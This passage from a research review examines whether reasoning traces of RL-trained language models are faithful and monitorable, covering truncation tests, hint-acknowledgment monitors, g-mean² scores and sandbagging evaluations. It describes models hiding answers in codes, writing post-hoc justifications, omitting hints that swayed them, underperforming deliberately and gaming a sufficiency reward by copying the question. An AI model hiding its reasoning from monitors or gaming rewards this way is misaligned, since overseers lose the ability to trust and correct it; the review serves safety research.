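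The low starting scores make it look as if the model learned more reasoning than it did. On MMLU, the untrained model scored 21.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it was probably failing to get an answer into its short trace. The example traces fit this explanation. Given a sum that begins 1 + 47 + 35 and ends with 78, the untrained model explained that one can add numbers step by step, in groups or in order of size, and ran out of tokens before adding any. The trained model wrote "1 + 47 = 48. 48 + 35 = 83" and continued to "683 + 78 = 761. The answer is 761." It then filled the remaining space with a remark about adding continuously. In another example, the untrained model listed the numbers and gave their sum as 2,314, although fifteen numbers below 100 can add up to at most 1,485.

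The trained trace is much more useful to a reader, who can check every step. But its last sentence states the answer, and that sentence alone would have earned almost as high a reward. The restriction also doesn't reliably produce such traces. Under the same training, Qwen3 4B improved from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K, but only from 0% to 0.5% on the sums.

### Damaging the trace

Viteri and colleagues tested how much each model relies on its trace by deleting random tokens from it, replacing characters or digits, or cutting off the beginning or end. In one experiment, the models read 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, wrote a trace of at most 50 tokens and predicted the article's next 100 tokens. Damaging a fifth of the trace lowered the log-probability of the true continuation by 0.235 more in the restricted model than in the unrestricted one. Damaging the whole trace raised the difference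 to 0.981, or a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

On the question-answering tasks, the restricted model's accuracy fell further than the unrestricted model's, by 25.0 percentage points on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU. The exception was the sums, where it fell by 1.5 points less.

Part of this difference is built into the test. If the entire trace is removed, the restricted model has nothing to work from, while the unrestricted model still has the question. The difference therefore depends heavily on how well the unrestricted model can answer without its trace. Even the unrestricted model needs a trace to add fifteen numbers, and on those sums replacing a fifth of the trace's characters made about half of the correct answers wrong in both models.

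ARC-Challenge is the opposite case. The unrestricted model could evidently answer many of these questions even when its trace was badly corrupted. The restricted model started from the same weights and has the question in context while it writes the trace, so it can probably reach many of its answers early too. In those cases, the trace only has to convey the answer to the final step, where the question is removed.

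The position of the damage supports this suspicion. Cutting tokens from the beginning of ARC traces hurt the restricted model by 43.9 points more than the unrestricted one, while cutting them from the end hurt it by only 6.9 points more. The information that mattered was therefore mostly near the beginning. The model may have named its choice first and explained it afterwards, or it may have opened by restating the question so that the reader could answer it directly. In either case, the later reasoning would not have been necessary. Viteri and colleagues print no ARC traces, so it is hard to tell which happened.

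### Other models as readers

Viteri and colleagues tested whether the traces carried answers in a private code that other models could not use. They gave Llama's GSM8K traces to Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, and measured the probability each assigned to the correct answer. These probabilities rose during training along with Llama's own. Mistral's Wikipedia traces also became more useful to Llama. Viteri and colleagues argue that GPT-2 could not decode a sophisticated hidden message, so the traces must contain reasoning in ordinary language.

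The result is good evidence that the useful content is in ordinary language, but weaker evidence that this content is reasoning, because any model that can copy a number benefits from a trace that contains "The answer is 761". In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the transfer between models comes from such statements. They cut traces from three stronger models into ten segments and gave four weaker models progressively longer portions. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, a weaker model that had to answer immediately usually failed until the answer appeared in the trace; 94.5% of first successes came at or after that point. The GSM8K test also measures an immediate answer, so copying could explain much of its result too.

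When the weaker models could continue reasoning from a partial AIME trace, 88% of their first successes came before the answer appeared. So the text before the answer was also useful, sometimes because it suggested an approach and sometimes because it contained intermediate results. Having models continue from partial traces would be a more demanding test for Markovian traces.

Another way to control for stated answers is to remove them. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) had a separate model delete explicit answers from traces before passing them between five reasoning models. On a set of medical calculations, sharing these traces raised the models' agreement rate from 25% to as much as 66%. The models also agreed more often on wrong answers, so a trace can be understandable to other models without being correct.

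Pal and colleagues also found that transfer can improve without removing the question, so better transfer during training is not specific to the Markovian restriction. They trained two small models with ordinary outcome-only reinforcement learning, and for both, other models agreed more often after reading the new traces. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, agreement rose from 11% to 39%, although the other models' accuracy with its traces stayed at about 30%.

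Transfer is also weak evidence of what happened inside the model that wrote the trace. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a judge model predicted other models' answers. Llama's traces raised the judge's exact-match score by 24.0 points for Llama's answers and by an average of 18.2 points for other models' answers. Most of the useful information was about the task and would have helped the judge predict any model's answer.

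There is some evidence that transfer becomes harder as models improve. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 traces from 12 models and had two small models continue from partial versions. More accurate models tended to write traces that helped the small models less, with a rank correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and ranked eleventh for helpfulness, but there were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the most accurate and ranked first.

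### An answer that comes before the trace

Viteri and colleagues claim that their traces are informative, meaning that the answer can be predicted from them. They do not claim full faithfulness, and they acknowledge that a model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a trace to support it.

This can happen in plain English. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained simple classifiers (probes) on the internal activations of five models just before the first word of the trace. On three of four yes-or-no tasks, the probes usually predicted the final answer very well. They then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. In one case, the model switched from a correct answer about a sports sentence to a wrong one, which it supported by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.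 A reader who saw only that trace could predict the model's answer, so the trace would pass a test of sufficiency. But the intervention, which the trace never mentions, had caused both the answer and the false premise.

Viteri and colleagues reply that, on a hard problem, the model can't finish the necessary sequential steps before it starts writing. They also argue that the KL penalty and the learning biases of gradient descent discourage private codes, making natural-language reasoning the easier solution to find.

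The first part matters most on question-answering tasks. In the Wikipedia experiment, a 50-token trace cannot hold a copy of the 100 tokens the model must predict. A GSM8K answer, however, needs only a few of the trace's 100 tokens, so the length limit alone does not stop the model from writing the answer there. Viteri and colleagues recognise this difference and rely on the difficulty of the question instead.

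He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, proved a version of the computational argument. They showed that for tasks that require more sequential steps as the input grows, no transformer, however it was trained, can keep its full accuracy on long inputs if its trace is replaced with something unrelated to the trace's content. In their experiments, erasing the traces of open reasoning models lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of competition mathematics problems. The theorem doesn't guarantee a loss of accuracy on a short question of fixed size. It also doesn't require the trace to be faithful or readable by humans, so it supports only the first part of the reply.

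Suppose the answer is one of 1,000 numbers and the frozen model could only guess it without written steps. If the trained model always names the right number immediately, this adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9, to the KL divergence between the two models. Hiding the number in ten choices between two equally likely synonyms adds 10 × ln 2, which is also about 6.9. Written steps can add much less, because after "683 + 78 =" the frozen model would probably write 761 as well. The KL penalty therefore favours a derivation over both shortcuts, but not an open statement of the answer over a hidden one. The open statement is still easier to learn, because the model can already use plain numbers but would have to learn a code.

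The evidence that learning biases favor using the written trace also holds only under certain conditions. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on synthetic chains in which the last step could be computed either from the previous step or directly from the prompt. The models were more likely to use the previous step if the direct computation was much more complex and the training data contained little noise. When the two computations are about equally simple, this bias does little to prevent models from bypassing the trace.

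All of these arguments weaken on easy questions. In one GSM8K example, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and the task is to find the difference in weight. The trained model wrote 120 / 10 = 12 and 120 − 12 = 108. A model may well be able to find 108 before writing anything. If the frozen model can too, naming the answer immediately incurs almost no KL penalty, and the two lines of arithmetic may be a correct explanation that the trained model didn't use to find the answer.

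They also weaken for stronger models, because more questions are easy for them. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to follow the final answer through the traces of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. On MMLU questions, the probes could often identify the answer long before a model that read only the trace could. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, probe accuracy started near chance and rose more gradually, in step with the text, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, probes could generally identify MMLU answers earlier in larger models.

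Probes can overstate how early a model settles on an answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe may pick up what the model is about to write next instead of a settled final answer. Boppana and colleagues also stopped the models partway and made them answer, which showed the same contrast between easy and hard questions without probes. As models become able to compute more without writing, they still need a Markovian trace to deliver the answer, but less of the work that produced the answer has to appear in it.

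## Outcome-only training on forty puzzle tasks

Most reasoning models are trained without the Markovian restriction. They can still see the question when they answer, and the reward depends only on the final answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) is the most direct test so far of what happens to the trace when only the answer is rewarded. In it, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained small models this way on 40 kinds of puzzle. Before and after training, they measured how much the answers depended on the traces and whether a reader could recover the answers from the traces.

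### Causal importance and sufficiency

Causal importance extends the truncation test of Lanham and colleagues. That test asks whether the answer changes, while causal importance records how far its probability moves. Take a trace of T tokens and the answer the model gave after it. Let p_k be the probability of that same answer when the experimenter cuts the trace after k tokens and makes the model answer at once, and let p_T be its probability after the full trace. Then

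causal importance = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. Each probability here stands for a biased coin that lands on either "this answer" or "any other answer". For two such coins,

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a coin in bits. The divergence is 0 for identical coins and can't exceed 1 bit.

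Suppose the experimenter forces an answer at five points, the last at the end of the trace. If the probability is 0.9 every time, all five divergences are 0 and so is the score. If it is 0.1 four times and then 0.9, each of the first four divergences is H(0.5) − H(0.1) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The fifth is 0, so the average is about 0.42.

| Probability of the answer at the five points | Causal importance |
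|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.42 bits |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.21 bits |

The last row could describe a model that works out the answer by the middle of the trace and uses the rest to check it. This model depends on its trace as much as the model in the row above does, but its score is half as high because the measure gives higher scores to traces that reach the answer late. The score is also unaffected by whether the answer is right.

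To measure sufficiency, Yu and colleagues first delete the answer from the trace wherever it appears word for word. They then ask a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the steps and return the answer reached by the model that wrote the trace, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two replies match and 0 if they differ. This is close to the completeness requirement of Jia, Benton and Easley, that the question should add nothing once the trace is known, but it applies to the verifier's answer instead of the model's own. A tidy solution that the model never used can therefore have perfect sufficiency and no causal importance. A second verifier, GPT-4.1-mini, gave almost the same scores, with a correlation of 0.97.

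### What happened to the traces

The puzzles came from ReasoningGym, a library of programs that generate problems and score the answers. They include small sudokus, ciphers, matrix rotations, equations and geometry. Yu and colleagues picked 40 of the more than 100 tasks, preferring those the starting model solved sometimes but not always. The starting model, Qwen2.5-3B, had been trained to follow instructions but not yet trained on reasoning with answer rewards. For each task they ran GRPO on 20,000 examples, with traces of up to 1,024 tokens.

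Accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. At the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting the trace short made little difference to the answer on those tasks. Higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model uses its trace. Because each measure fell on only about half the tasks, the experiment doesn't show that outcome-only training generally damages traces.

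Some of the traces no longer contained any reasoning, though these traces weren't deceptive. On Futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, the trained model wrote that the "player needs to solve the Futoshiki puzzle" and gave no steps. On the same task, a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model ended up writing "reasoning process here", which is the placeholder text from its prompt. On a bit-counting task, one outcome-trained model's trace included the phrase "elsewhere as it were" among made-up words.

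Causal importance and sufficiency after training correlated with their initial values, with rank correlations across tasks of 0.40 and 0.62 respectively. One would expect this if training mostly reweights traces that the model already writes, although correlations of this size leave room for other influences. Gains in accuracy correlated with gains in sufficiency (0.57) but had no significant correlation with gains in causal importance (0.17). Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks where accuracy rose by less.

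The 50-point mark is probably not a real threshold. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, the same training raised accuracy by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. Causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. A large gain may simply mean that the model has learned a procedure it can't carry out without writing down the steps.

Results for other models were similar but not identical. Qwen2.5 1.5B ended with low scores on most tasks. The 7B version's sufficiency generally improved, but its causal importance was still near zero on some tasks, so its traces became easier to follow while some of its answers still didn't depend on them.

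### Training without a trace

If a model doesn't use its trace on a task, it should be able to learn that task without one. Yu and colleagues tested this by training a second set of models that had to answer immediately after the question. The rest of the training stayed the same.

On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models without traces did about as well as the reasoning models, scoring an average of 0.053 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. On the other tasks, they scored an average of 0.18 lower. The models without traces are different networks and may have found other methods, so the control does not show what happened inside the reasoning models. But it does show that models can solve these tasks without a trace and that training can improve their ability to do so. Together with the truncation results, it is strong evidence that the reasoning models were also solving these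 tasks without relying on their traces.

On such tasks, a careful derivation and a placeholder receive the same reward, so a trace can become empty while accuracy rises, even without any pressure to deceive.

### Two remedies

As a first remedy, Yu and colleagues collected worked traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, for eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on these traces, but not on the final answers, and then ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

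| Worked traces used first | Causal importance at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without worked traces and reached 0.5 to 0.63 with more of them. A handful of examples was enough to change what the same reward reinforced, probably because the model had rarely written useful steps on these tasks before, so reinforcement learning had few to select. Once such steps were common and improved the answers, the reward reinforced them.

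The other remedy needs no stronger model. Yu and colleagues added a reward for either the causal importance or the sufficiency of each trace to the reward for its answer. When the two rewards had equal weight, the rewarded measure rose, the other measure generally rose too, and final accuracy stayed about the same. Three further runs with the causal-importance reward supported the accuracy result, although the models learned more slowly at first. On tasks the starting model could hardly solve, the added rewards did not reliably improve accuracy.

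A model can exploit a sufficiency reward by copying the question into its trace, so that the verifier no longer needs the question separately. Yu and colleagues built a stricter version that also removes paraphrases of the question from the trace before the verifier reads it. Sufficiency still improved under this version, so copying doesn't explain the whole gain.

However, the sample traces show that neither measure requires correct reasoning. In a task about rearranging a binary string with the fewest swaps, the model trained for causal importance filled two lists with three-digit numbers that have no apparent source and concluded "The answer is: 557". The model trained for sufficiency counted ten swaps for each of two patterns, then gave −1 as the minimum "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps". Both traces are more specific than the vague ones they replaced, but their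 reasoning is wrong.

In an independent test, *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a more serious problem. It used both measures as added rewards for Gemma-3-4B, training the model on two ReasoningGym tasks and testing it on five unseen ones. With the causal-importance reward, accuracy on the unseen tasks was 34.2%, compared with 41.8% after outcome-only training and 37.0% for the untrained model. Traces averaged 316 tokens, against 1,890 after outcome-only training, and 31% of steps were informative, against 52%. When a planted hint changed the model's answer, the trace acknowledged the hint 10.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% after outcome-only training. The sufficiency reward gave higher accuracy, 43.8%, but the traces acknowledged only 13.3% of such hints.

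Yu, Chen and colleagues argue that a truncation reward can teach a model to put little useful information in its trace. The final answer is then closer to a random guess, so it is more likely to change wherever the trace is cut. After training for causal importance, only 30% of traces explicitly derived the answer. Yu, Chen and colleagues also inserted a sentence revealing the answer at different positions in otherwise unchanged traces. A truncation score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 depending only on the position. The toy traces above are similarly sensitive, since moving the answer from the third point to the fifth doubles the score.

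The two groups' results may be compatible. In the earlier experiment, many traces were nearly empty after outcome-only training, so a reward for any dependence on the trace could only add content. Gemma already wrote long traces, so the same reward could also remove content. Other changes to the training, including the alternative that Yu, Chen and colleagues propose, aim to avoid this weakness.

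### The argument that answer rewards favour correct reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. (This is a different group from the one behind CoVRL.) They divide the traces for a question into correct and incorrect ones. A correct trace expresses accurate and necessary logic that leads to the right answer. Let c be the probability that the model writes a correct trace, α the chance of a right answer after a correct trace, and β the chance after an incorrect one. The average reward is then

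μ = cα + (1 − c)β

Under GRPO, with many samples per question and σ for the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantage of each kind of trace is

correct traces: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ
incorrect traces: −c(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, correct traces have a positive advantage and incorrect traces a negative one. Training therefore makes correct reasoning more common, even though the reward depends only on the answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues call α > β the Logic Prior, because they expect pretraining to have taught the model that sound steps lead to right answers.

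The strength of this effect depends on the gap between α and β. Suppose one trace in five is correct, and correct traces lead to the right answer 90% of the time.

| Chance of a right answer after an incorrect trace | Advantage of correct traces | Advantage of incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.46 | −0.36 |
| 88% | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | −0.44 | +0.11 |

The 10% row represents a hard problem that the model can't solve without sound reasoning. In the 88% row the model hardly needs its trace, and the preference for correct reasoning is about 29 times weaker. When the model takes its answer entirely from the question, the quality of the trace makes no difference, so α equals β and the preference disappears. This presumably happens in many of the puzzle tasks with low causal importance. The 99% row has the same success rates as the earlier example of honest arithmetic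 and a shortcut, and there the reward favours the incorrect traces.

The Logic Prior is thus an assumption about the task, including its answer format, as well as the model. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that flawed reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer when there are few options, which raises β. Adding options reduces lucky guesses, and making the wrong options more plausible makes flawed reasoning more likely to end in one of them.

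The assumption is safest when a task can't be solved without written steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies such a puzzle. The model sees the shuffled links of two chains and has to find the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can do this in one step for chains of every length. The paper proves that rewarding only the final answer leads a simplified one-layer transformer to follow the chain link by link. The proof requires enough training examples that start near the end of the chain. Without them, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after an exponentially long time.

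One of their experiments with language models is a useful comparison because it started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model of the same family and size as in the main puzzle experiment. The model had to solve systems of equations in which variables depend on one another. Training only on the hardest problems gave 52.9% accuracy on such problems, while training on a mixture of difficulties gave 96.2%. On a version with a single chain of dependencies, 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the chain back and then computed the values forward in order. Similar training therefore produced orderly working on this task but empty traces on others. A plausible explanation is that this task requires written steps, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

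### Correct reasoning is not the same as faithful reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues also tested their claim on real mathematics. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after outcome-only training on about 17,000 problems. Given enough attempts, the base model found as many right answers on the AIME competition as the trained one. But some of its right answers were lucky. In one geometry problem, it wrongly assumed that a rhombus was a square and still got the right answer, 480. The researchers also scored the models by counting a solution only if the answer was right and a separate model read the trace and judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead, even with 1,024 attempts per problem.

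They then repeated the training and tracked the traces throughout. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the training questions correctly almost every time. Yet for the median question, only about 70% of the correct answers came with correct reasoning. Outcome-only training can't remove the remaining reasoning errors, because once every answer to a question is right, all advantages are zero. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found a group of questions on which reasoning quality among correct answers stayed low throughout training.

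The limits of the optimistic view are clearer in models that reason about images. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), outcome-only training raised accuracy on five benchmarks but did not raise the share of answers that were both right and backed by consistent reasoning. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that the share of responses whose trace was correct and matched the answer generally declined during such training.

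All of these studies judge whether the steps written in the trace are right or fit the answer, while causal importance measures whether the model's answer depends on those steps. A model can write a correct derivation of an answer it already had, which counts as correct reasoning for Wen, Liu and colleagues but is unfaithful. Their theorem doesn't distinguish this derivation from one the model actually used, because both count as correct traces. A positive gap between α and β does require something in the trace to affect the answer, but that could be just the closing line.

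A trace can also combine wrong reasoning with a right answer. Yu and colleagues print a trace from the MATH experiment as an example of clearer and more detailed reasoning after training. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|, which is a square with an area of 4.5. The trained model wrongly described the region as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and calculated ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. The trace earned the full reward because the answer was right. The model may have relied on the mistaken triangle, which would make the trace faithful, or it may have reached the answer first and then found numbers to fit it. The text alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

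The Gemma experiment measured reasoning quality and hint acknowledgment in the same models. Outcome-only training raised the average rate of solutions with correct answers and correct reasoning from 39.2% to 41.4%, while the rate at which traces acknowledged influential hints fell from 20.2% to 18.8%. Both changes are small, but they show that written reasoning can improve without becoming more likely to acknowledge what influenced the answer.

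### Small models and narrow tasks

The main experiment used models of at most seven billion parameters, and the detailed results come from a single model with three billion. Traces were limited to 1,024 tokens, and most of the tasks were short puzzles with a fixed format. Frontier models train on many kinds of problems together, often with far longer traces, so the figure of 19 tasks out of 40 is not an estimate for them.

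It is unclear whether a larger model would depend more or less on its trace. One reason to expect less dependence is that more tasks are easy for a stronger model. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted an error into one step of a correct trace, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. For Gemma-2-9B, numerical errors led to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time on grade-school word problems, but 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. On the easy problems, the model usually reached the right answer without mentioning the error. A model trained for reasoning also followed inserted errors less often in general. Jia and Mu attribute this to self-checking, so resistance to a damaged trace doesn't always mean that a model ignores its trace.

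Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, found a difference in the other direction. They trained models to rate image quality, rewarding scores close to human ratings, and then gave each model a trace written about a different image. The trained 7-billion-parameter model mostly ignored the wrong trace, and the correlation between its scores and human ratings fell only from 0.89 to 0.81. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.39, so the larger model still relied on the trace much more.

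Before training, the smaller model had followed the wrong trace almost completely, and its correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.05. Training nevertheless made its traces more useful. When the untrained model scored images using the trained model's traces, its correlation rose to 0.88. Replacing a trace with meaningless filler made almost no difference to any of these models, even the untrained one. A misleading trace could therefore change a score that the model could produce about as well without reasoning.

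## How monitorability changes during a reinforcement learning run

The puzzle experiments compared traces from before and after training. Other researchers have tested models at intervals during a run, mostly to measure monitorability rather than causal importance. They use the hint test to check whether a reader of the trace can tell that the hint changed the answer. This usually becomes easier early in training, then the improvement slows, stops or partly reverses.

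Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the share of traces mentioning an influential hint rose at first during outcome-only training, then levelled off well below 100%. Their paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), is also the source of the 25% figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, concludes from such a plateau that scaling up reinforcement learning will not make traces reliably faithful.

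The share of traces that mention a hint is an incomplete measure of monitorability. If a model mentioned the hint in every trace, including those where it ignored the hint, a monitor could not tell whether the model had used it.

### A score for monitorability

Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this problem in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) with a score called g-mean². It is the product of two rates:

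g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of other answers that it does not flag. A monitor that flags every answer has a true negative rate of 0, so it scores 0.

With hints, the first rate needs a correction, because the model would sometimes have given the hinted answer anyway. Let p₁ be the probability of the hinted answer with the hint in the prompt and p₀ its probability without the hint. The share of hinted answers attributable to the hint is then

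R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

and the true positive rate is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags, divided by R and capped at 1. The true negative rate is the geometric mean of two rates, one for prompts without the hint and one for responses that saw the hint but gave another answer.

Suppose a hint points to the wrong option B. Of 200 responses with the hint, 100 answer B, and the monitor flags 40 of these. It also wrongly flags 19 of the other 100. Of 200 responses without the hint, 20 answer B, and the monitor flags none of the 200. Then:

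- p₁ = 0.5, p₀ = 0.1 and R = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8
- true positive rate = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5
- true negative rate = √(1 × 0.81) = 0.9
- g-mean² = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

The correction assumes the best case for the monitor. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the corrected rate is an upper bound on how often the monitor detects answers that the hint caused, and derives a matching lower bound. In the example, the hint caused at least 80 of the 100 B answers. If all 40 flags fell on those 80, the monitor caught half of them. If 20 of the flags fell on the 20 answers that would have been B anyway, it caught a quarter.

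This matters during training because a model's susceptibility to hints can change. Suppose the same model later answers B only 40 times in 200 with the hint, and the monitor still flags 40% of those answers. R falls to 0.5, the corrected rate rises to 0.8, and the score rises from 0.45 to 0.72 if nothing else changes. But the detection rate could now be anywhere from 0 to 80%, so we can't conclude from the higher score alone that the traces reveal more about the hint. Scores based on the upper and lower bounds can also move in opposite directions. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, training raised the upper-bound score by 12.45 points and lowered the lower-bound score by 6.22.

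Random noise can also produce a false trend. *Monitoring Monitorability* included a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), and the score on this test appeared to fall late in a frontier model's reinforcement learning run. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, later traced the fall to sampling noise. By that stage the model was hardly sandbagging any more. When the true effect is zero, about half of the estimates still come out positive by chance. The original method kept all of these, so the monitor lost points for failing to detect sandbagging that had not happened.

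The revised method draws 30 samples in each condition, uses 60% of them to test whether the effect is clearly above zero, and computes the score from the rest. From about step 600, too few questions passed the test for a reliable score. The correction removes the evidence of a decline, but it doesn't show that monitorability stayed constant after that point.

### Eight hundred steps on different kinds of data

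Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, describe the findings of both earlier groups as an early improvement that often gives way to a plateau or decline. The "free gift" is the early improvement, which developers get without training for it. To find out when it happens, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B and a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, both of which had already learned to write long traces. They trained the models on mathematics, code, science, instruction following (prompts with requirements that a program can check) or mixtures of these.

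Each main run used GRPO for 800 steps, with 16 responses per question and at most 4,096 tokens per response. The reward was based on the answer, with a small bonus for following the required format. The hints for multiple-choice questions included a Stanford professor's opinion, leaked grading code and an answer obtained through unauthorised access. The monitor was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

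| Training data | Early gain in g-mean² (steps 0–300) | Late gain (steps 300–800) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| All data | +0.15 | +0.09 |

These figures are averages across both models and across tests in science, code and general knowledge. They exclude the mathematics tests, so the late decline after mathematics training occurred in other subjects. Training on a subject did not always improve monitorability in that subject. Science training slightly lowered Qwen3-4B's score on science questions and lowered its scores on code and sandbagging much more.

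Xiong and colleagues calculated gains in a way that exaggerates the contrast between early and late training. The early gain is the highest score in the first 300 steps minus the starting score, while the late gain is measured from that early peak. A score that fluctuated around a constant level would therefore show an early gain and little or no late gain. The scores are probably noisy too, because the hint tests used only four hinted responses per question and kept every question with a positive estimated effect, although they excluded whole test sets in which hints had less than a five-point effect. The late loss of 0.04 is therefore weak evidence of a real decline. The gains from the full mixture are more convincing because they continued after the early peak.

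Instruction-following data also helped when it came last. Xiong and colleagues trained on the other subjects for 600 steps and then on instruction following for another 600. Qwen3-4B's score peaked at 0.639, compared with 0.542 without instruction-following data, and the smaller model's peaked at 0.566, compared with 0.420. These runs were 50% longer than the others, which may account for part of the difference.

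Better performance did not reliably bring better monitorability, so a developer can't infer from rising accuracy that the traces are becoming easier to monitor. On mathematics, the two were positively correlated for the smaller, distilled model and negatively correlated for Qwen3-4B. On code, the correlation was positive for Qwen3-4B but often negative for the distilled model. Training purely on instruction following improved the distilled model's monitorability but made its task performance substantially worse. Among models without this training, the ability to follow instructions had a weak or even negative correlation with monitorability.

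### Narrower outputs and more attention to the prompt

Xiong and colleagues looked for internal changes that accompanied higher monitorability scores. One was lower entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token. For the distilled model on a set of medical questions, the correlation between entropy and monitorability was about −0.82. They suggest that training concentrates the model's output on a smaller set of reasoning patterns, which are easier to monitor.

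This can't be the whole explanation, because narrowing can make mentions of the hint either more or less common. It could lead a model that mentions the hint in most of its traces to do so in nearly all of them, or eliminate the mentions from a model that rarely makes them. In the two-trace example near the start, the policy gradient likewise widened whichever lead already existed.

Attention weights, which measure how much a Transformer draws on each earlier token when computing its output, give a better clue. Monitorability rose as attention to the prompt increased, in both the trace and the answer, but fell as the answer drew more on the trace. A model that goes back over its prompt has more chances to mention a hint there. This could also explain why instruction-following data helps, since the model is rewarded there for meeting each requirement in the prompt.

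These results make it plausible that monitorability can rise while faithfulness does not. Suppose training teaches a model to begin every trace by restating the prompt and saying whether it trusts the professor. The model may then choose the professor's answer directly and add a derivation it never uses. The monitor would correctly flag the answer, but most of the trace would still be unfaithful. Xiong and colleagues call this risk a "false sense of monitorability".

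Their follow-up test suggests the opposite. They changed the conclusion at the end of prepared traces, most of them from a stronger model, and checked whether the model's final answer followed the changed conclusion. Qwen3-4B checkpoints with higher monitorability followed it more often on most tasks, but the link was less consistent for the distilled model. Attention weights do not measure causal influence, so this intervention is the stronger evidence that answers depend on something in the trace. However, it changes only the conclusion, so a model could pass by copying the closing line.

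The results on difficulty suggest a similar gap. Models had higher monitorability scores on easier questions, such as those in MMLU science, than on harder ones, such as those in the graduate-level GPQA. Xiong and colleagues propose that the model can work out the easier answers within its trace, so the trace helps produce the answer. Yet the probes of Boppana and colleagues suggested that DeepSeek-R1 depended less on its trace for easy questions, where it often held its answer well before the text revealed it. The models and the monitoring tasks differ, but a trace can clearly disclose a hint without being where the model works out its answer.

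Training on hard problems gave worse results than training on easy ones. After 400 steps on mathematics, the distilled model scored 0.39 with easy problems and 0.21 with hard ones, averaged over four domains. On mathematics tests alone, it scored 0.06 after training on hard problems. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of correct answers for reinforcement learning to reward.

### Longer traces

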